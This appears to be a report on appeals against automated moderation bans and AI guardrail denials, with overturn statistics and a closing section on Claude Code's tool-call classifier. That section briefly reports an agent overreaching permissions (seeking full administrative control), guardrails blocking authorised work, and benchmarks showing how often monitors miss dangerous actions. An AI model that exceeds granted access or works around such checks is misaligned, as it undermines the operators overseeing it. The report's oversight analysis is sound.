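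Users on Reddit complain that automated systems reject their appeals and that no person ever answers. These are individual complaints, mostly from people who lost, so they can't show how often this happens, but the company's timestamps could. For example, if the company refused an appeal three seconds after it arrived with three files, nobody had read the files.

The administrator adds that she was investigating an attack on her school and attaches the incident report. Anyone can type "I am a network administrator", so the reviewer has to consider how easily somebody could have invented the explanation afterwards. Her message of 14 May at 09:40 is useful because she mentioned the attack and the isolated test machine before the guardrail had blocked anything, when she had less reason to prepare an excuse.

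### Choosing the reviewer

The reviewer needs to know the subject, as well as have the independence and language skills set out in the Santa Clara Principles. The administrator's appeal needs a reviewer who can distinguish analyzing ransomware from making it. Assigning similar appeals to reviewers at random can help detect those who don't know the subject well enough. If one reviewer reverses 3% of decisions while colleagues reverse 25%, a supervisor should read the appeals that reviewer rejected.

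Reviewers may also defer to the machine. Someone who sees "malware development, 0.83" at the top of a file may read the rest as a criminal's work. In Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, most testers let a clearly dangerous command through. The testers were approving an agent's request, and no user had told them the machine was wrong, so the result doesn't apply directly to appeals. It does show that people can approve a machine's mistake without noticing it.

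A company can test how much its reviewers defer to the classifier. Suppose it takes 400 appeals and hides the classifier's label and score in a random half of them. If reviewers reverse 60 of the 200 cases without the label and 38 of the 200 with it, the label is probably influencing them, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred such tests. The test doesn't show which group decided better; experts would have to judge a sample from both to determine that. A simple precaution is to make reviewers enter a provisional answer before they can see the label or score.

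### Whether AI should hear appeals against AI

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would give AI more power to find violations and handle appeals. That month, it flagged Camille Hanson's Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and deception. Hanson ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. She appealed, but a week later Meta refused, told her it would permanently delete her information and ruled out another review. More than 60,000 people have since signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

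According to Constantin's account, which draws on The New York Times's reporting of July 2026, a Meta spokesman said the company's new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had asked about. That is a fair reason not to count the five bans against the new tools, but it doesn't explain why the owners could not get the mistakes corrected.

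The 13% figure is an average from Meta's own tests, according to a fuller statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). It means that for every 100 mistakes human staff make, the tools make 87 on the same decisions. The average could hide worse results in some languages. Anonymous Meta employees told The Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, though these are impressions rather than measurements.

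Even if the figure holds in every language, it describes the tools' initial enforcement decisions. The cases that reach an appeal reviewer include a much higher share of the first system's mistakes. If 100 wrongly banned users appeal, human reviewers who miss 10% of wrongful bans will leave 10 of them banned. An AI reviewer might miss only 8.7% in a general test, but if it is built on the same model as the first system, it may misread the same posts and leave 50 of these users banned. Some cases will be hard for both humans and machines, so human reviewers could also leave more than 10 banned. The company has to test the AI reviewer on decisions that the first system got wrong.

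There are good arguments for using AI to review appeals. It can read a long conversation in seconds, and it costs little enough that everyone can get a review on the day they appeal. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier also stopped the dangerous command far more often than the human testers did. A second model can correct a mistake if it has information the first lacked, such as the administrator's earlier message.

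But a model that rereads only the content would not have helped Athenia Rodney, because the right decision depended on who controlled her accounts. Attackers can also send an AI reviewer hundreds of differently worded appeals until one succeeds.

It makes sense to let AI reverse decisions quickly but not make the final refusal. The other guardrails usually still apply after a wrongful reversal, but a user whose appeal is wrongly refused may have no further recourse. The AI reviewer should use a different model from the original classifier, and a person should decide any case where the reviewer would uphold the loss of an account. Article 20 makes no exception for decisions in the user's favour, so a platform it covers would also need staff to supervise the reversals.

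### Appeals from banned spam accounts

A company that bans millions of spam accounts needs people to review only the appeals, which answers the common objection that there are too many bans for people to review. Suppose it bans two million accounts in a month, and 20,000 of the owners appeal. At five minutes each, the appeals would take about 1,670 hours, or the work of 14 people who each spend 120 hours a month reading cases.

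A triage rule would reduce the work further:

1. A person reads the appeal if the account is more than 90 days old, has ever paid, belongs to an organisation, or stands accused of something grave such as child abuse.
2. Software restores an account if bulk registration was the only ground for the ban and the owner passes a phone check. Staff review a random 2% of these reversals.
3. Software groups the remaining appeals by shared evidence, such as the same sign-up script. A reviewer examines that evidence and reads 60 randomly chosen appeals from each group. If all 60 come from spammers, the company refuses the group. If even one comes from a genuine user, staff read the whole group.

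Suppose 6,000 appeals meet the first test, 2,000 meet the second, and the other 12,000 fall into 40 groups of 300. If every group turns out to be spam, staff read about 8,440 appeals, which takes six people. The rule still makes some mistakes. When all 60 sampled appeals in a group of 300 are spam, the group could still contain genuine users, though probably no more than 13. Each refusal should therefore offer a phone check, and a person should read the appeal of anyone who passes it.

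It is unclear whether refusing a group in this way would satisfy Article 20. Article 20 has no exception for spam, although Article 17 does. A platform that wants to be safe could pay for the 14 reviewers and use Article 23 against people who keep flooding the system.

### Deciding and giving reasons

The company had already reversed one of the administrator's three blocks, which leaves too few to support her suspension. If the reviewer stopped there, the blocks of 27 May and 2 June would stay on her record, and one more mistake before 26 June would suspend her again. The reviewer therefore reads those two messages as well. Both fit the administrator's account that she was working out the damage, and the malware policy permits analysis for defence.

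When a case remains doubtful, the reviewer might choose a milder measure, such as a warning instead of a suspension. If a restriction takes away someone's account, it seems right for the company to have to show that a violation occurred, since it holds most of the evidence.

An adequate reply to the administrator could read:

> We lifted your suspension on 5 June at 14:20 UTC. It was based on three blocked messages. We had already reversed the first block on 18 May, but our suspension software had not received the correction. We have also reversed the other two blocks, because you were asking how ransomware behaves so that you could limit the damage, which section 4 of our malware policy permits. None of the three blocks now counts against you.

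Reasons matter more when the user loses, because the user then has to decide whether to appeal further. A decision refusing an appeal should answer the user's best argument and explain how to take the case to an outside body or a court. If a company's refusals only repeat the wording of the original notice, the reviewers have probably not considered what users wrote. A supervisor can check this by reading 50 refusals alongside the appeals that prompted them.

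### Repairing the harm

Reversing a decision in the record does not automatically undo its effects. On 17 October 2026, the day of nationwide protests in the United States, Meta deactivated the Instagram account of the organisers, No Kings, because its AI had mistaken the day's unusually high activity for a sign of a bot. Ballweber (2026), in *Unrühmliche Unternehmensgeschichte*, reports that the account was unavailable for hours and that its administrators remained locked out for a while after it was publicly visible again. Meta apologised, but the organisers could not recover the time they had lost on the day of the protest. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that Meta's platforms also restricted a Florida Senate candidate and the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula da Silva, that autumn, which Meta also attributed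 to errors in its systems.

A company can reduce such losses by reviewing appeals in order of how soon a correction would become useless. The administrator's suspension ends on 17 June, so a reply on 16 June would give her back one day. Permanent measures should wait until the appeal is over. If a company deletes an account's content during an appeal, the owner may win and get back an empty account.

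The company also has to trace what depended on the mistake. Another developer, Ed Andersen, described how a problem paying for fried chicken froze his Google Payments account, which stopped his advertising income and then led to the suspension of monetization on his YouTube channel. Lifting the first freeze might not lift the other two restrictions. In a chatbot service, a mistaken block can raise an account's risk level or switch on stricter filters. If the records list the flags behind each restriction, reversing a flag can trigger a search for everything that relied on it. A paying user may also be owed a refund for the days lost.

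Checking restored accounts after 30 days is a good way to find incomplete repairs. If many are restricted again, the reversal may have left an old flag or count in place.

### Correcting similar cases

The administrator's appeal has exposed a fault in the suspension software, which still counts reversed blocks. The company can search for every active suspension based partly or wholly on a reversed block, recount the remaining blocks, and lift the suspension if there are fewer than three. It can do this without reading any messages or requiring users to appeal.

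Discord, a chat platform, had a much larger fault of this kind in 2026. Its software flags uploaded images that look similar to known harmful material. Because a similar image may not be the same one, Discord intended to pause the user's uploads while an employee checked it. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* quotes the company as saying that a bug banned the accounts instead and also stopped the bans from being lifted automatically. It affected about 8,200 accounts from May onwards and another 200 over one weekend in early July. The weekend bans hit people who had posted grid-like images, such as chessboards and screens from the game Minecraft. Discord's technology chief apologised, and the company unbanned everyone affected, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*.

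Discord's admission followed a week of public complaints, but a single appeal in May could have revealed the fault. A reviewer who saw a harmless picture would naturally reverse the ban and close the case. If the reviewer had also asked why the user was banned when the procedure called only for pausing uploads, the answer would have led to every other account affected by the same fault.

To reverse such bans together, a company needs each record to show which system flagged the image, the restriction that system should have imposed, the restriction it did impose, and the result of the employee's check. It can then search for accounts still banned that the matching system flagged but nobody confirmed as violating the rules. Without the result of the check, it would have to choose between unbanning everyone, including people who had uploaded real abuse material, and examining thousands of images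 again. Recording the result would also mean the company could run the same search every night and find the fault within a day.

Errors of judgement are harder to correct in bulk. The filter blocked the administrator's first message because it hadn't received the message before it, and the same thing has probably happened to other users. The company can rerun the filter on the blocked messages it still holds, this time including the earlier messages. Suppose 600 of 5,000 now score below the threshold. A lower score doesn't prove that a block was wrong, so reviewers read a random 100 of the 600. If 97 were harmless, the company could reasonably reverse all 600 blocks, accepting that it will clear about 18 messages that did break the rules. If only 60 were harmless, somebody should read the other 500.

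The company should then notify the users, including those who never appealed. Some of them may have taken the block to mean their question was forbidden and stopped asking.

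## What appeal outcomes show about mistakes

The overturn rate is the share of decided appeals in which the reviewer reverses the original decision. For many services it is the only public evidence of how often restrictions are wrong, but it covers only contested decisions. Social media platforms publish these figures in much more detail than AI companies do.

### Complaints to the platforms

Users contested 165 million moderation decisions directly with the platforms in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Nearly all of these disputes probably concerned the platforms' own rules. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms and only 1% in response to reports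 of illegal content.

The reports for the second half of 2025 were the first to follow a common template. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up those of the very large platforms. The platforms disclosed outcomes for 45.3 million complaints and had fully or partly reversed the original decision in 17.7 million of them (39.1%). Without TikTok, the largest contributor, the rate is still 35.5%, but it varies greatly between services.

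| Service | Complaints, July to December 2025 | Reversed fully or in part |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million together | 30–40% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |

In August, most of these services published reports on the first half of 2026. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in that period, 94.1% of them by software without human review.

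### Why the rates differ so much

Marketplaces are at the top of the table, but their reversals often don't show that the original decision was a mistake. For example, a marketplace may remove a listing because the seller never uploaded a safety certificate, then restore it once the seller sends one. The removal was correct when it was made, but it still counts as a reversal.

Automation probably explains part of TikTok's overturn rate. If software removes a video and a person looks at it only when the user appeals, the appeal is the first human check. A platform that sends doubtful videos to moderators before removing them will correct some mistakes before anyone can appeal, so its overturn rate will be lower.

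Unfounded complaints may lower YouTube's reversal rate. In the same half-year, YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for filing manifestly unfounded complaints, more than 90% of the total for all very large platforms. But a company that wrongly rejects valid complaints would also class many of them as unfounded. YouTube's own accuracy figures also suggest that it rejects valid complaints. Trujillo and colleagues found that it reported a precision of 86.4% for automated moderation of users' content, which means that about 14% of those restrictions were wrong. People who complain ought to be right more often than the average restricted user, yet YouTube reversed only 9.6% of their complaints.

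TikTok's figures are odd in a different way, because its reversals alone exceed all the errors that its precision figure allows, even before counting wronged users who never complained. It reported a precision of 97.6%, meaning that 2.4% of automated restrictions were wrong, and 258.7 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms. Its reversals came to about 7.1 million, equal to 2.8% of that number. The counts don't cover exactly the same decisions, since a complaint can concern a video that TikTok restricted months earlier or one that it left up. Still, a company could easily arrive at a precision of about 97% by treating every decision that nobody had overturned as correct, and such a figure would add no information to the appeals data.

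A company's overturn rate also depends on whether it counts invalid appeals, which can be most of the total. Automattic's *Report Appeals*, for example, classes 159 of 161 appeals as invalid. If a company receives 1,000 appeals, discards 800 as invalid and reverses 100 decisions, its overturn rate is 10% with the invalid appeals included and 50% without them.

A service's overall reinstatement rate can also differ widely from its rate for one type of violation. Snapchat reinstated 11 accounts after 465 appeals over hate speech, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Snapchat's hate speech moderation report under Code of Conduct*. That rate, 2.4%, is about a fifth of its rate for all complaints.

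### Decisions by out-of-court bodies

Independent bodies don't share the platform's interest in upholding its decisions, so their results could be a useful check on internal review, but the headline figures are confusing. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. For the second half of the year, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 7,770 decisions across all very large platforms, of which 85.5% went against the platform.

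In August 2025, Appeals Centre Europe began issuing large numbers of default decisions in users' favour for missing content. Its monthly output rose from 110 decisions to 818, according to its first *Transparency Report*. Default decisions probably account for most of the rise, so it doesn't show that platforms suddenly got much worse.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists 7,378 default decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 separately from 2,907 cases in which the centre's staff reviewed the content. Staff overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of the reviewed cases, or 59%. Including the default decisions would raise the users' success rate to 88%.

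| What the user disputed | Cases decided after reviewing the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform left up content the user had reported | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform removed the user's content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended the user's account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The 59% average mostly reflects the first row, which covers alleged false negatives. Other people can see and report these on social media, but not in a private chat. The other two rows are closer to what a guardrail does.

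Account suspensions are the closest match to an AI company's bans, but the evidence on them is thin. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspensions. It asks the platform for the last piece of content that led to each one, but platforms often reply that they cannot find it or send something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. The cases the centre could review may therefore be those with the best-preserved evidence, and the 35% might not hold for the rest. In the first report, where most suspension cases ended by default, the figure was above 90%.

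The merits decisions are also not representative of ordinary complaints. Users submitted 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 internal complaints that platforms had refused. People who challenge a decision a second time probably have stronger cases than most. These few disputes are far too unusual a group to support the claim that 52% of all the refusals were wrong, which would mean that platforms missed more than 14 million mistakes in six months.

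Platforms also don't always restore content after a user wins an appeal. By August 2025, Meta had carried out about half of the decisions against it that it had responded to, around 100 cases. The centre later sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society organisations, mostly about hate speech, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

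Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals on its Transparency Hub. The table combines updates from February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The percentages are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
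| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The last column only approximates the overturn rate, because a user who appeals in late June may get an answer in July.

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic's systems may have banned a larger share of innocent users, or its reviewers may have become better at recognising them. A single fault like the one at Discord could also have caused thousands of wrongful bans that Anthropic then reversed together. The hub doesn't break the totals down by cause, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

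These percentages are not error rates for Anthropic's classifiers, because the company also bans accounts for breaching its terms of service and for use from unsupported regions. If a location check wrongly places a user in an unsupported country and she gets her account back by proving where she lives, her appeal corrects a mistake, but no classifier judged her messages. The two updates from 2025 mention only Usage Policy violations, while those from 2026 add the terms and the region rules, so the later totals may include kinds of bans that the earlier ones excluded.

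The series also omits everything short of a ban, such as the rerouted health questions that Adiniaev and colleagues counted.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives totals for the first half of 2026 for government requests for user data and reports of child sexual abuse material (126,597 reports). It gives no total for banned accounts or appeals. For the EU, OpenAI publishes yearly spreadsheets on the services it treats as covered by the Digital Services Act, including information on complaints.

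An appeal rate calculated from those spreadsheets would make appeals look rarer than a rate based on closed accounts, because of how OpenAI counts restrictions. If OpenAI removes a piece of content and closes the account that posted it, it counts two actions. Its count of suspensions also includes warnings, which few people are likely to appeal. OpenAI cautions that its figures may not be comparable with those of other services or other periods.

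More reports should follow, because very large platforms and search engines must report at least every six months. The European Commission says their first report under the stricter rules is due within six months of designation, which for ChatGPT means by the end of February 2027. That report may still omit complaint outcomes. Google Search, which has the same legal status, reported 17.8 million complaints without any outcomes.

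Google publishes European figures for Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not for Gemini, its AI chatbot. YouTube's 9.6% therefore can't be used to estimate how often Google wrongly suspends people from its AI tools.

### From reversals to wrongful bans

How many of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 were wrongful? There are two simple ways to answer.

- If the only wrongful bans were those that Anthropic reversed, there were 42,000, or 0.4% of the total.
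- If the people who didn't appeal were wronged as often as those who did, about 10.6% of all bans were wrongful, which comes to 1.2 million.

The second answer is almost 29 times the first, and the truth could lie outside both. To see why, separate the steps between a wrongful ban and a recorded reversal. The wrongly banned user has to appeal, and the reviewer has to recognise the mistake. Some reversals will also be mistakes themselves, because a convincing spammer can win an appeal. So:

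wrongful bans = (reversals − mistaken reversals) ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of those who win)

Anthropic's figures supply only the number of reversals. The other quantities in this table are invented.

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Of those, how many win | Mistaken reversals | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 12,000 | 30,000 | 0.3% |
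| 100% | 100% | 0 | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 80% | 2,000 | 250,000 | 2.2% |
| 3.5% | 100% | 0 | 1.2 million | 10.6% |
| 3% | 60% | 2,000 | 2.2 million | 19.5% |

The first row is below the lower answer because some of the 42,000 reversals were undeserved. That row also makes the extreme assumption that every wronged user appealed, so the real number of wrongful bans is very likely higher than 42,000. The last row is above the upper answer, and its assumptions are less extreme. It assumes that reviewers miss four in ten wrongful bans among the people who appeal, and that wronged users appeal slightly less often than everyone else.

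Wronged users may appeal less often than abusers, although one would usually expect the opposite. Someone who has lost two years of work conversations has a strong reason to complain, while a spammer with 5,000 accounts can open more. But a person who tried a chatbot once may never notice the ban, and someone who struggles with the language of the notice may give up. Professional abusers can automate their appeals, and they have a reason to, since a restored account is worth money and an appeal is free.

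Spam affects the upper estimate most. Suppose 10 million of the 11.4 million accounts were bulk registrations, all banned correctly, and none of their owners appealed. The 398,000 appeals would then have come from the other 1.4 million accounts, an appeal rate of 28%. If the users in that group who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the total would be about 148,000 wrongful bans instead of 1.2 million. The estimate could therefore fall by almost 90% if Anthropic disclosed how many of the banned accounts were bulk registrations.

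The ban figures also count accounts rather than people. If one spammer owned 5,000 of the banned accounts, the share of banned people who were innocent would be higher than the share of banned accounts that belonged to innocent people.

### Two explanations for a low overturn rate

Two companies can publish the same appeal totals even if one wrongly rejects far more appeals than the other. Each might ban 100,000 accounts, receive 5,000 appeals and reverse 150 bans, for an overturn rate of 3%. At the first company, 150 of the people who appealed might be innocent, and the reviewers reverse all of their bans. At the second, 1,500 might be innocent, but the reviewers reject 1,350 of them because the appeal form has no space for an explanation and the reviewers mostly confirm the classifier's decision.

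The most direct test is to review the refusals again. Each company draws 300 of its 4,850 refused appeals at random and gives them to experts who don't know the earlier result and can ask the users for evidence. The experts should find no wrongful refusals at the first company and about 84 at the second. Finding none in 300 would still be consistent with a wrongful refusal rate of up to about 1%, far below the second company's 28%.

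Other figures would help, and a company could take most of them from its existing appeal records:

- The overturn rate for each ground of ban and each system that triggered it. An average of 3% might combine 1% for spam with 30% for a faulty malware classifier.
- The reason for each reversal. A ban that was wrong from the start should count separately from one that the company lifted because the user sent a missing document or because the rules changed.
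- The numbers of appeals that were invalid, abandoned or still open. A company can keep its rate low by leaving difficult appeals undecided.
- The share of appeals that a person read, and the overturn rate with and without new evidence. If users who attach documents do no better than those who send a blank form, the reviewers may not be opening the documents.
- The share of restored accounts that the company later bans again. A high share suggests that reviewers are too lenient, unless the same faulty classifier is repeating its mistake.

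A higher overturn rate doesn't prove that an appeals process is good either. In the second half of 2025, Facebook and Instagram reversed their decisions in 30–40% of complaints. In the same period, the European Commission criticised Meta for giving users no proper way to explain their appeals. Meta denied breaking the law and pointed to changes it had already made to its appeals tools, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. If the Commission was right, Meta's reviewers found many mistakes they could see from the content alone but probably missed others that only the user could have explained.

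A company's overturn rate can also rise over time without its bans becoming less accurate. Suppose the second company adds a text box to its appeal form and trains its reviewers, and its overturn rate climbs from 3% to 20% because more innocent users get their accounts back. A manager paid to keep the overturn rate down would have had a reason to leave the form as it was.

Even complete figures on appeals leave out the 95,000 banned users at each company who never appealed. To estimate how many of them were innocent, each company has to review a random sample of all its bans, appealed or not.

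## When the guardrail blocks an agent's action

When a guardrail blocks a tool call, the agent receives the denial and usually tries something else within seconds. The user may not notice until later, if at all. A wrongful denial can still leave the user's work undone, and a wrongful approval can let the agent destroy the employer's data.

### What happens to a tool call

Claude Code's auto mode handles tool calls in a fixed order, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*:

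1. The software applies any matching rule that the user or the employer has written. A deny rule blocks the call, an allow rule lets it run, and an ask rule brings up a prompt for the user.
2. If no rule matches, the agent can read files and make most edits inside the project folder without a check.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives the reason. In most sessions this is only the name of the rule that the classifier matched, such as "Data Exfiltration".

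After a block, the agent can try a narrower action. At Anthropic, an agent told to set up read-only access to billing data tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked the attempt. The agent could still have completed the task by assigning a read-only role.

After repeated denials, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, but in an unattended run there may be nobody to ask. According to Anthropic, auto mode originally ended such a run, but now it skips the blocked action and the agent continues with the rest of the task. A developer may therefore find the job unfinished, with only the denials in the log to explain why.

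Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, has a similar check called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that most actions are either on lists of approved commands or run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a command can do. A small model judges the rest and returns an explanation to the agent. Before deciding, the model can open files in the project, for example to find out what a script does. Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, normally doesn't receive even the results of the agent's tool calls, because they may contain hostile text.

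### Who can overrule a denial

The user and the employer have the authority to overrule a guardrail because they bear the consequences of its decisions, whereas the agent loses nothing when it is blocked. A block delays the user, and if the guardrail lets through a deletion it should have stopped, the employer loses data and a colleague may lose a week's work. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the restriction holds until the user lifts it in a later message, even if the agent concludes that the review has taken place.

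Users who disagree with a denial may want to run the action once, allow similar actions in future, or have the classifier corrected. Claude Code has a separate route for each.

| Request | What changes | Who can grant it |
|---|---|---|
| One-time override | The blocked action runs once | The user, for most blocks |
| Standing rule | Similar actions run in future | The user for their own sessions, an administrator for the whole organisation |
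| Error report | Nothing at first | Any user can send one, but only Anthropic can correct the built-in classifier |

For a one-time override, the user can mark the call for a retry in a list of recent denials or approve it in the conversation. The approval has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't let the agent overwrite a branch's shared history, because it doesn't name the branch. The user can't clear some blocks this way, such as those on sending secrets to an outside service. For these, the user has to leave auto mode and approve the step by hand, or run the command themselves.

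If the agent needs a destination throughout a task, Anthropic recommends adding it to the list of trusted infrastructure. For a command that the user never wants reviewed again, Anthropic recommends writing an allow rule. A developer's personal exception can override an ordinary block rule that the employer has given the classifier, but not a deny rule in the employer's managed settings, which applies before the classifier runs.

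An override is only weak evidence that the classifier was wrong. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, so a classifier retrained on every override would partly learn their habit of clicking "approve". But if a user keeps overriding the same mistaken denial without reporting it, the error remains for everyone else.

### A denied branch deletion

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to remove some old branches, which are separate lines of work in her firm's code repository. Deleting a branch on the shared server removes it there for the whole team. At 14:05 she tells her agent, "Delete the remote branches listed in cleanup.md." The agent opens the file, finds four branch names and issues a command to delete them from the server. The classifier blocks the command under a rule against deleting things that the agent didn't create and the user didn't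 name.

She had asked for this deletion, but the classifier received only her message and the command, so it could not check whether the agent had taken the four names from the file or made them up. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness and accepts it in order to keep tool results away from the classifier.

The agent deletes the developer's local copies of the four branches, which the classifier allows, and tells her that the remote copies remain. At 14:11 she replies, "Delete login-old, login-test, tax-2024 and export-v1 from the server. We merged them all in October." The agent repeats the command, and this time the classifier allows it.

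An ordinary decision record would contain the classifier's input, version and result. For a tool call, the firm should add these fields:

| Extra field | Value in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call with arguments | Delete four named branches from the server, in the repository "ledger" | What exactly would have happened? |
| Instruction said to authorise it | The 14:05 message, with cleanup.md as it stood at that time | Had the user asked for this? |
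| Permissions in force | Auto mode; no rule on branch deletion; the agent's login can delete any branch | What else could have stopped the action? |
| State before the action | The latest commit on each branch | Can anyone restore what the agent deleted? |
| What the agent did next | Deleted the local copies at 14:06, repeated the remote deletion at 14:12 | Did the denial prevent anything? |
| Override | The developer, at 14:11, for this action only; "merged in October" | Who accepted the risk, and on what grounds? |

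The copy of cleanup.md matters most in a dispute. If somebody edits the file that evening and the firm has kept no copy, a reviewer can't establish whether the developer had requested all four deletions. The reason for the override matters if it turns out to be false. If tax-2024 still contained a colleague's unmerged work, for example, the developer's override would have caused the loss of work that the classifier's first decision had protected.

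The classifier correctly applied a rule that requires the user to name what she wants deleted, but it blocked something she had authorised, so whether the denial was a false positive depends on the standard used. The record should allow both findings, because they lead to different repairs. Anthropic or the firm can change the rule if it is too strict, and the firm can supply any information the classifier lacked. Claude Code lets a customer's software attach a note to a tool result for the classifier to read, and that note could contain the four names.

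The developer's error report would be most useful if it included a test that later versions of the classifier must pass. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, built 50 scenarios for this purpose. Each presents one operation with four sets of evidence about permission, two that allow it and two that forbid it. The branch deletion would make a good pair of tests, in which the classifier should allow the command when the file lists all four branches and block it when the file lists only three. A new version that allowed every branch deletion would fail the second test.

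Such tests also show the new errors a fix introduces. On another set of 1,215 requests, Jing and colleagues tested a model that wrongly approved only one forbidden request. They then added a second AI reviewer, which caught that request but also rejected 171 lawful requests that the model had approved.

### What the logs contain by default

Some of these fields already exist in commercial logs. Anthropic says the log entry for a permission decision in Cowork, an agent in its desktop app, can include the permission mode, the classifier's verdict and the rule it matched. A shared identifier connects the entry to the user's prompt and to everything else the agent did in response, so an investigator can follow what happened after a denial. Anthropic also lists separate values for a user's temporary and permanent approvals.

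The logs often lack the details a reviewer needs most, though. By default, current versions of Cowork leave out the text of prompts, the arguments of tool calls and the name of the matched rule. In Claude Code, a company has to switch on this kind of logging, and Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists separate switches for prompts and arguments, both off by default. With only the main switch on, the accounting firm's log could record that the classifier had blocked a shell command at 14:06, but not which branches the command would have deleted. The firm can fill part of the gap with a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs after each denial with the exact input of the blocked call.

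Cowork's log also separates a "block" from two kinds of failure, where the classifier gave no usable verdict or the check couldn't run or finish. The action stops in all three cases, but a failure doesn't mean the action was judged to be wrong. Such failures can be common. When Jing and colleagues asked a small model to justify its decisions in a structured format, it gave no usable decision on 117 to 124 of 160 requests, depending on the run. Every failure blocked the operation, so a simple count of blocks would have made the model look very cautious. Once the researchers forced the output into the right format, every decision was usable.

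### Published error rates

In the tests in the table below, Claude Code's check missed between 11% and 81% of dangerous or unauthorised actions. Anthropic also reports a lower rate, 5.7%, on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Two of the tests in the table come from outside Anthropic. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces YoloFS-Ext, in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that damages the project.

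| Test | Cases | Missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first evaluation | 52 overeager actions; 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's experiment with paid testers | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not measured |
| AmPermBench, all actions | 253 actions that changed something | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| AmPermBench, classified actions only | 160 of those actions | 70.3% | 31.9% |
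| YoloFS-Ext | 102 dangerous tasks; 102 harmless twins | 62.7% ended in harm | 3.9% |

Most of the difference comes from the cases. AmPermBench places things the agent may change next to similar things it may not. For instance, a user asks the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", and the system also contains a job with nearly the same name that the agent must leave alone. The researchers listed in advance what the user had authorised for each request. They warn against comparing their results directly with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary work.

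Anthropic's account of its own misses makes the higher figure plausible. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, when one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. A benchmark made up almost entirely of questions about consent should therefore produce many more misses than a normal working day. On AmPermBench's branch-cleanup tasks, the classifier blocked only 5 of 22 unauthorised actions, and it also blocked 2 of the 10 authorised ones.

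The two AmPermBench rows differ because 93 of the 253 actions were file edits, which Claude Code doesn't send to the classifier. Fifty-one of these edits were unauthorised, and all of them count as misses in the first row. That row shows what a user experiences, while the second shows how well the classifier judges the actions it receives.

The false positive rates also have different denominators. Anthropic's 10,000 tool calls came from its employees' everyday sessions, in which most actions are plainly harmless. AmPermBench includes only actions that change something, taken in response to requests designed to be hard to judge. Repeated attempts raised its false positive rate further. When the classifier blocked an authorised restart of several services, the agent tried restarting them one at a time, and each new denial counted as another false positive.

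All of these figures have weaknesses. Anthropic's 17% comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases, so sampling error alone gives a plausible range of roughly 9% to 30%. AmPermBench used one agent model, ran each request once and used another AI model to label the actions, although a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 labels. It also tested the April 2026 version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since changed.

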